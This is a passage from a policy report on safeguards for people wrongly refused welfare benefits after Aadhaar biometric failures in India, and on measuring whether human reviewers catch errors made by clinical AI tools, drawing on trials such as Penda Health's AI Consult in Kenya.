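- In August the central government let farmers in Madhya Pradesh sell pulses at the support price through a nominee if their fingerprints kept failing. Prokerala's *Centre relaxes PSS procurement norms for MP farmers facing Aadhaar biometric failures* (2026) describes it as a one-time exemption. The farmer still has to come in person, and the nominee has to pass a password check, a biometric check and a photograph check.
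- In October the social justice ministry issued a rule for a school scholarship under which no child loses the money because an Aadhaar check fails. Officials verify the child through listed documents instead, according to The Indian Awaaz's *Govt makes Aadhaar mandatory for Children Scheme of PM CARES* (2026). Patrika's *आधार के बिना भी मिलेगा योजना का लाभ* (2026) seems to describe the same notification under a headline announcing benefits without Aadhaar.
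- Jammu and Kashmir clarified that face checks were optional for people collecting rations, as Kashmir Life's *Face Authentication Not Mandatory for Ration Collection in Jammu Kashmir, Govt Clarifies* reported.

The scholarship rule is the clearest model because it provides for a result, not just another attempt. The Jammu and Kashmir clarification matters because the Aadhaar authority has begun introducing face checks for ration distribution, according to Patrika's *चेहरा दिखाइए, पहचान कराइए* (2026). A face check can help a labourer with worn fingerprints if the shop accepts either, but requiring a face match from everyone only changes who fails.

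**Local override with audit** gives the decision to someone who knows the claimant. In Krishna district, Andhra Pradesh, village revenue officers could authenticate a person when the technology failed. A survey there found that 2% of beneficiaries had been refused rations because of a technical failure, and that officials resolved these cases quickly. Krishna is the state's richest district, so other districts may find local override harder.

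Random audits can answer much of Telangana's objection that officials sell their discretion. Suppose an anganwadi worker invents five overrides a month, and a supervisor visits a random tenth of the people served through overrides. The worker has a 59% chance of escaping notice in the first month but only about a 4% chance over six months. The auditor should look for false claimants and not punish a high number of overrides, or workers will go back to turning women away.

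**Notice before cancellation** suits pensions and ration cards because the decision comes from a database and nobody is waiting at a counter. The notice should name the record behind the decision. Maher Bee could have answered "you own this car" far more easily than "you are not eligible". A letter may not arrive, or the family may be unable to read it, so if nobody replies, officials should visit the home rather than cancel the benefit. Muralidharan and colleagues would put the burden of proof on the government and ideally require both a field visit and at least 12 consecutive months in which a linked card goes unused.

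**A deadline for correction** limits the harm when the other safeguards fail, but it needs a consequence, because officials who ignored earlier complaints can also ignore a deadline. If nobody has decided an appeal within two weeks, a state could automatically restart the pension and pay the arrears. Having to pay arrears would give the state a reason to decide appeals quickly. At ₹2,750 each, the 67,614 pensions that Haryana restored were worth about ₹186 million for every month they were stopped.

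| Safeguard | Who pays when the machine is wrong | Who pays when the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with no exception | The family, with its food or income | Nobody, if the check catches it |
| Serve first, investigate later | The state, for the investigation | The state, until the investigation ends |
| Second means of identification | The family, in time and travel; those without one lose the benefit | The state, if the document is false |
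| Local override with audit | The worker, in time and perhaps blame | The state, until an audit finds it |
| Notice before cancellation | The family, in time, but it keeps the benefit | The state, during the notice period |
| Deadline for correction | The family until the deadline; the state afterwards, if it pays arrears | The state, if it misses the deadline |

For the anganwadi ration, it would probably be best for the worker to serve a woman she recognises and record why, and for the supervisor to audit a sample. Workers currently bear much of the cost of failed checks. Anna, a worker in Jharkhand, earns ₹10,500 a month and spends nearly ₹1,000 of it taking women to the block office 12 kilometres away, where the signal is strong enough for verification.

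Before cancelling a pension or ration card, the state should give notice, visit the person at home and keep providing the benefit while it checks. An appeal with a deadline is still necessary, but it helps only those who use it. Preeti never complained, so an office that waited for complaints would have recorded no problem in her case. Muralidharan and colleagues suggest phoning large numbers of beneficiaries to ask whether they received what they were due, which improved delivery when they tried it in Telangana. The calls should include people the state has recently removed from its lists.

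## Measuring whether human review catches errors

Phoning people a state has removed from its lists can uncover wrong refusals that nobody complained about. Health, farming and teaching programmes need similar checks, because the usage totals they usually publish don't show how many errors reviewers catch.

### What a programme should record

| Figure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
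| Escalations answered | Questions that got a usable answer in time, as a share of all questions passed on, plus the longest waits | An average hides the people who waited longest |
| Override rate | Outputs that a reviewer set aside, as a share of those reviewed | It does not show who was right |
| Correct overrides | The share of a sample of overrides that an independent expert agrees with | The expert may share the reviewer's mistaken belief |
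| Errors that passed review | Wrong outputs that took effect, as a share of all wrong outputs | It stays at zero if nobody looks for them |
| Outcome for the person | Whether they got the treatment, food or money, and after how many days | It can change for reasons unrelated to the tool |

Indian programmes have published some figures on human review. In ASHABot's trial, 7% of forwarded questions got an agreed answer, and Noora Health's nurses rejected 17.8% of the emergency flags from TRACE. Neither programme has published how many of its reviewers' decisions were right.

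The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it is also the easiest to misread because it does not show how many errors reviewers missed. Suppose two health centres each receive 1,000 outputs from a tool, and the community health officer (CHO) at each centre overrides 20 of them. At the first centre, the tool was wrong 20 times and the CHO caught every error. At the second, the tool was wrong 200 times and the CHO caught 20 of the errors. Both centres report an override rate of 2%, but 180 wrong outputs took effect at the second.

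A high rate is just as ambiguous, because the tool may be poor or the reviewer may be rejecting good advice. Other records can help explain a change in the rate. If it falls just after the developer has corrected the software, the tool has probably improved. If it falls while the software stays the same and the queue grows, the reviewers may be rushing. But a programme can only be sure if it finds out the right answer for at least some cases.

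### Re-reading a random sample

For most programmes, the most useful check is to have independent experts re-read a random sample of cases, including ones the tool did not flag. TRACE left about 124,000 messages unflagged in its first months of use. If clinicians re-read a random sample of 1,000 of these and found 10 emergencies, or 1%, the estimated total would be about 1,240 missed emergencies.

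Another random 1,000 might have contained 6 emergencies or 15, so the estimate needs a range. The usual 95% range is 0.48% to 1.83%, or about 600 to 2,270 missed emergencies. A sample of 4,000 with the same 1% rate would roughly halve that range, to about 890 to 1,680. Even if the clinicians had found no emergencies in the first 1,000, the rest could still contain more than 300.

Despite this wide range, finding only 10 missed emergencies in a sample of 1,000 would be good evidence that the software does better in live use than in testing. The earlier estimate of 4,000 to 5,500 missed emergencies, based on TRACE's test results, would mean 32 to 44 in a sample of that size.

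The people who re-read the messages also make mistakes, which matter more when emergencies are rare. A clinician who wrongly called one in 100 harmless messages an emergency would report about 10 emergencies in this sample even if it contained none. Two clinicians should therefore read each message separately, and a third should settle disagreements. At a minute per message, the first two readings would take about 33 hours in total. The organisers should also mix in some flagged messages and hide both the flag and the nurse's decision, so that the readers don't just follow them.

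Re-reading works less well for screening tools, because a record of someone's cough doesn't show whether they have TB, so someone has to test them. In the earlier example of a district with the stricter cut-off, 10 of the roughly 9,000 unflagged people had TB, so testing 1,000 of them at random would find only about one case. A programme could find more cases with the same number of tests by sampling more heavily among people just below the cut-off, as long as it corrects for this when estimating the total number of missed cases.

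### Planting known errors

A supervisor can measure a reviewer's attention more directly by putting cases with known errors into the queue. If a reviewer catches 30 of 40 planted errors, the catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 87%. The test would also distinguish the two health centres in the example, since the first CHO would catch nearly all the planted errors and the second would miss most of them.

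The planted cases must be invented or taken from closed files, and the software must stop them before any advice reaches a patient. They should resemble real mistakes. Any reviewer will notice a record that lists a man as pregnant, but may overlook a due date that is wrong by three months. Errors that experts find when re-reading a sample are a good source. Some planted cases should be correct outputs that look odd, to measure how often the reviewer rejects good advice.

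Reviewers should know that the programme plants errors, but not which cases contain them. Planting errors frequently would make reviewers more alert than usual, so the results would overstate how many errors they usually catch. Supervisors should use the results to fix workloads and training. If supervisors use the results to scold individuals, staff may start overriding anything doubtful to protect themselves.

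To estimate how many real errors get past reviewers, a programme has to combine the catch rate with an estimate of the tool's error rate. If a tool is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and reviewers catch three-quarters of those errors, about 12 or 13 will get through.

### Comparing the tool, the worker and both together

The first two checks measure errors, but not whether the worker and the tool do better together than either would alone. In the trial of doctors using GPT-4, the model seemed to help slightly, but it scored much higher alone than the doctors did with it. Studies of AI tools often don't report how the tool scores alone.

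*Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck 2026) describes a way to compare a worker's performance with and without a tool. At two clinics in Nigeria, a community health worker examines a patient and writes a note. A language model comments on the note, and the worker writes a second one. A fully trained medical officer, who also sees the patient and is in charge of the care, then judges both notes without knowing which came first. Because both notes are about the same patient, the trial needs fewer patients than one comparing separate groups. However, the second note may be better just because the worker thought about the case twice. Asking some workers to revise their notes without feedback would measure this effect.

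The *Global Learning Agenda on Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a review by the global health non-profit PATH, includes an Indian comparison from the telemedicine non-profit Intelehealth. Twenty clinicians worked through written cases, alternating between those with AI suggestions and those without. With the AI, diagnostic accuracy improved by 12% and consultations were about two and a half minutes shorter. However, the clinicians chose better tests, advice and referrals without the AI, which a programme measuring only diagnosis would have missed. Some of the AI's suggestions were not feasible in rural India, which partly explains the difference.

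The correct diagnosis was among the AI's top three suggestions in 90.5% of cases. PATH does not report how often the clinicians chose the correct diagnosis, so the result doesn't show how well they could tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Intelehealth contributed the account of its own study.

### How Penda Health measured its AI safety check

A study in Kenya is the best available model for a programme that wants to measure review in everyday care. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested a tool called AI Consult at 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health, a social enterprise. The software reviews the clinician's work, which reverses the usual roles. As the clinician fills in the patient's record, a language model reads it and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to open and acknowledge a red warning, but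 can then ignore it.

In a study of 39,849 visits between January and April 2025, Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians at each clinic. For the other half, the software ran in "shadow mode": it recorded the warnings it would have given but did not show them. The researchers could therefore see how clinicians handled the same kinds of problems without a warning.

To judge the care, 108 doctors reviewed the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis, 13% fewer in treatment, 32% fewer in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in ordering tests.

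Many errors remained, as the published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. These percentages are less reliable than the difference between the groups, because two doctors who read the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Such disagreement affects both groups alike, so it is unlikely to have created the improvement.

Penda's most useful everyday measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last signal on any part of the record was still red. At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the warnings were hardly acting on them. Penda then made the software faster, had respected colleagues coach the others, and showed each clinician how their rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group. The tool's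 effect on errors also grew after the first month, when it had reduced treatment errors by only about 4%, a difference that could easily have been chance.

A clinician may leave a warning red because they never saw it, saw it but did not read it, or read it and rejected it for a good reason. The doctors' re-reading helps show how often ignoring a warning was a mistake. The doctors found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the treatment signal ended red, so the clinician's treatment was acceptable in about a third of those visits. They also found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the signal ended green, and a programme that tracked only unresolved warnings would have missed all of these errors. For decisions about tests, the colour had no clear relation to errors.

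The rate also becomes less trustworthy once managers reward low rates, since clinicians can learn to write notes that satisfy the software. Korom and colleagues measured a 19–22% reduction in treatment errors when language models graded the visits, but 13% when doctors did. One possible reason for the gap is that a model was already influencing the notes. A programme that uses AI to check its reviewers should therefore have people re-check a sample.

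One death shows why the records must include whether a warning appeared on screen. A baby with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died early in the study. The software had produced several red warnings that recommended oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing. Nobody could tell whether the clinician had seen them, because red warnings did not appear reliably at that stage and Penda was not yet tracking whether clinicians acknowledged them.

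Review also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. The extra 3.4 minutes is nearly three times the length of an average eSanjeevani conversation. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several of the researchers work for OpenAI or Penda.

### Whether patients got better

Fewer recorded errors do not guarantee healthier patients. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered. Patients' behaviour can also be a poor guide to quality. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they had got what they wanted.

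A later, larger trial in the same network measured patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult from April to July 2025. The NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which supported the work, describes it as one of the first randomised trials of generative AI to measure patient outcomes.

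Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. Failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate slightly favoured the tool, with a range from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients. These results make a large benefit unlikely but don't rule out a small one. Clinicians with the tool again wrote better notes and treatment plans, as judged by Kenyan family doctors.

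These doctors also re-read 1,000 red warnings. They considered 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The doctors judged the clinician's response justified in only 28.4% of cases, which an override rate could not have shown. The trial gave clinicians no extra incentive to act on the warnings, which may be one reason why the benefit to patients was small or absent.

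The trial by Agweyu and colleagues had enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failure, but it would have needed more than 100,000 to detect a modest change in hospital admissions or deaths. No single district could run a trial that large, but eSanjeevani handles more than twice that many consultations in a day. The health ministry could randomise which doctors see the diagnosis suggestions, though following up the patients would be far more work than enrolling them.

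A trial of a whole service can show whether patients benefit, but not whether the human review was responsible. To learn that, a programme could also randomise the review where this is safe. For example, it could randomly choose which low-risk questions a nurse reviews before the chatbot replies and which she reviews afterwards.

### Why the Kenyan results may not apply to ASHAs

Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then work under supervision for another year. They diagnose illnesses and prescribe medicines, and their clinics have a laboratory and a pharmacy. If software flags an antibiotic as unnecessary, a clinical officer can remove it from the prescription. An ASHA, with a few weeks of training, can usually only refer the patient, so any benefit from the software depends on whether a doctor is available.

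The closest Indian equivalents to Penda's clinicians are Community Health Officers (CHOs) and the doctors on eSanjeevani. But Penda's private city clinics were unusually well prepared, even compared with the settings where these groups work. They had used electronic records since 2017, and their managers could examine every warning. An Indian programme can copy the random assignment, the shadow mode and the blind re-reading, but should not expect the same reduction in errors.

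### Indian trials and official tests

A trial in West Bengal comes closest to testing AI with human review in India. According to DecenTrialz's *Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Model (LLM)-Enabled Nurse Treatment Planning*, 672 adults with complaints such as fever, diabetes or high blood pressure will each see a nurse who uses an AI tool and a doctor who gives standard care, in random order. Assessors will score recordings of both consultations without knowing which is which. ClinicalTrialsFinder's page of the same title calls the trial a pilot and gives a start date of January 2026.

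The trial could show whether a nurse using AI can provide care as good as a doctor's, which matters where doctors are scarce. But the trial can't show how much the AI adds or whether the nurse corrects its mistakes, because no nurse works without the tool. A few recordings in which the tool gave wrong advice would be worth studying separately.

Another trial in rural West Bengal, *Healthcare Provider vs. AI Communication and Chronic Disease Behavior in Rural India* (AEA RCT Registry), randomly gives some health providers communication training and some patients access to an AI chatbot. It concerns patients' behaviour more than error detection. CHW Central (2025) summarises an Indian randomised trial in which trained community health workers took over some diabetes care using simple digital tools, and concludes that this can improve outcomes. That is encouraging for supervised village workers,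 but the summary does not describe the tools as AI.

The government's main testing effort concerns the software itself. In February 2026 it launched BODH, a platform from the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur and the National Health Authority. Developers can send a model to be run on anonymised Indian health data without seeing the patients' records. The platform assesses performance, robustness, bias and how well the model works in new settings (India Med Today, 2026). The government also hopes to improve the handling of hospital insurance claims (Rediff, *How India Is Leading The Way In Health AI Benchmarking*, 2026). The Press Information Bureau describes BODH as a way to validate tools before wide deployment, but it is unclear whether a state must use it before buying a tool.

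A good benchmark score would not show whether a tired nurse notices the model's mistakes, and the benchmark might not include the errors that users encounter. Clinicians had found the English answers of SMARThealth GPT, a pregnancy chatbot for ASHAs, highly accurate. But when an ASHA asked aloud in Telugu about vomiting (*vanthulu*), the software mistook the word for *panthulu* and replied about vaginal discharge. PATH argues from this case that developers should test language and clinical accuracy together.

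PATH drew on a network of more than 60 institutions to identify what evaluations of such tools lack. Most evaluations had scored a model's answers by their word overlap with a reference answer, which doesn't show whether the advice is safe. The network wants shared measures of safety and usability, more trials in real clinics, evidence on costs, monitoring after launch, and ways for clinicians to report problems.

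The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's 2026 health AI strategy recommends monitoring tools after launch, especially higher-risk ones, and using the results when deciding whether to update, re-test or withdraw them. But the strategy is voluntary, and ICTworks points out that it includes no plan for changing government purchasing so that payment depends on results. Until that changes, officials probably have their best chance to demand evidence when a contract comes up for renewal.

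### A checklist before renewing a contract

An official can ask the supplier and the programme's own staff these questions. If the answer to question 2 or 5 is no, nobody knows whether the review works, and a short extension to find out would be safer than a full renewal.

1. Who reviews each kind of output, and how many paid hours do they have for it? Compare the hours with the number of cases.
2. Does the log record each output, whether it reached the worker's screen, what the worker decided and when? The department should be able to read the log without the supplier's help.
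3. What share of escalated questions got a usable answer within the time limit, and how long did the slowest tenth wait?
4. What is the override rate for each reviewer, and what share of a sample of overrides did an independent expert agree with?
5. In the past year, has anyone independent of the supplier checked a random sample that included unflagged cases? Ask for the number of errors and the 95% range.
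6. What share of planted errors did reviewers catch, and how many correct outputs did they reject?
7. Did these checks cover every language and script that people use, and the districts with the weakest phone signal?
8. How many flagged people received the test or treatment they needed? For welfare schemes, how many wrongly refused people got their food or money back, and after how many days?
9. Has the supplier changed the model or the cut-off since the last check? If so, who repeated the tests?
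10. What does the service cost once the reviewers' time is included?
11. Who can suspend the tool, and can workers continue to serve people without it?
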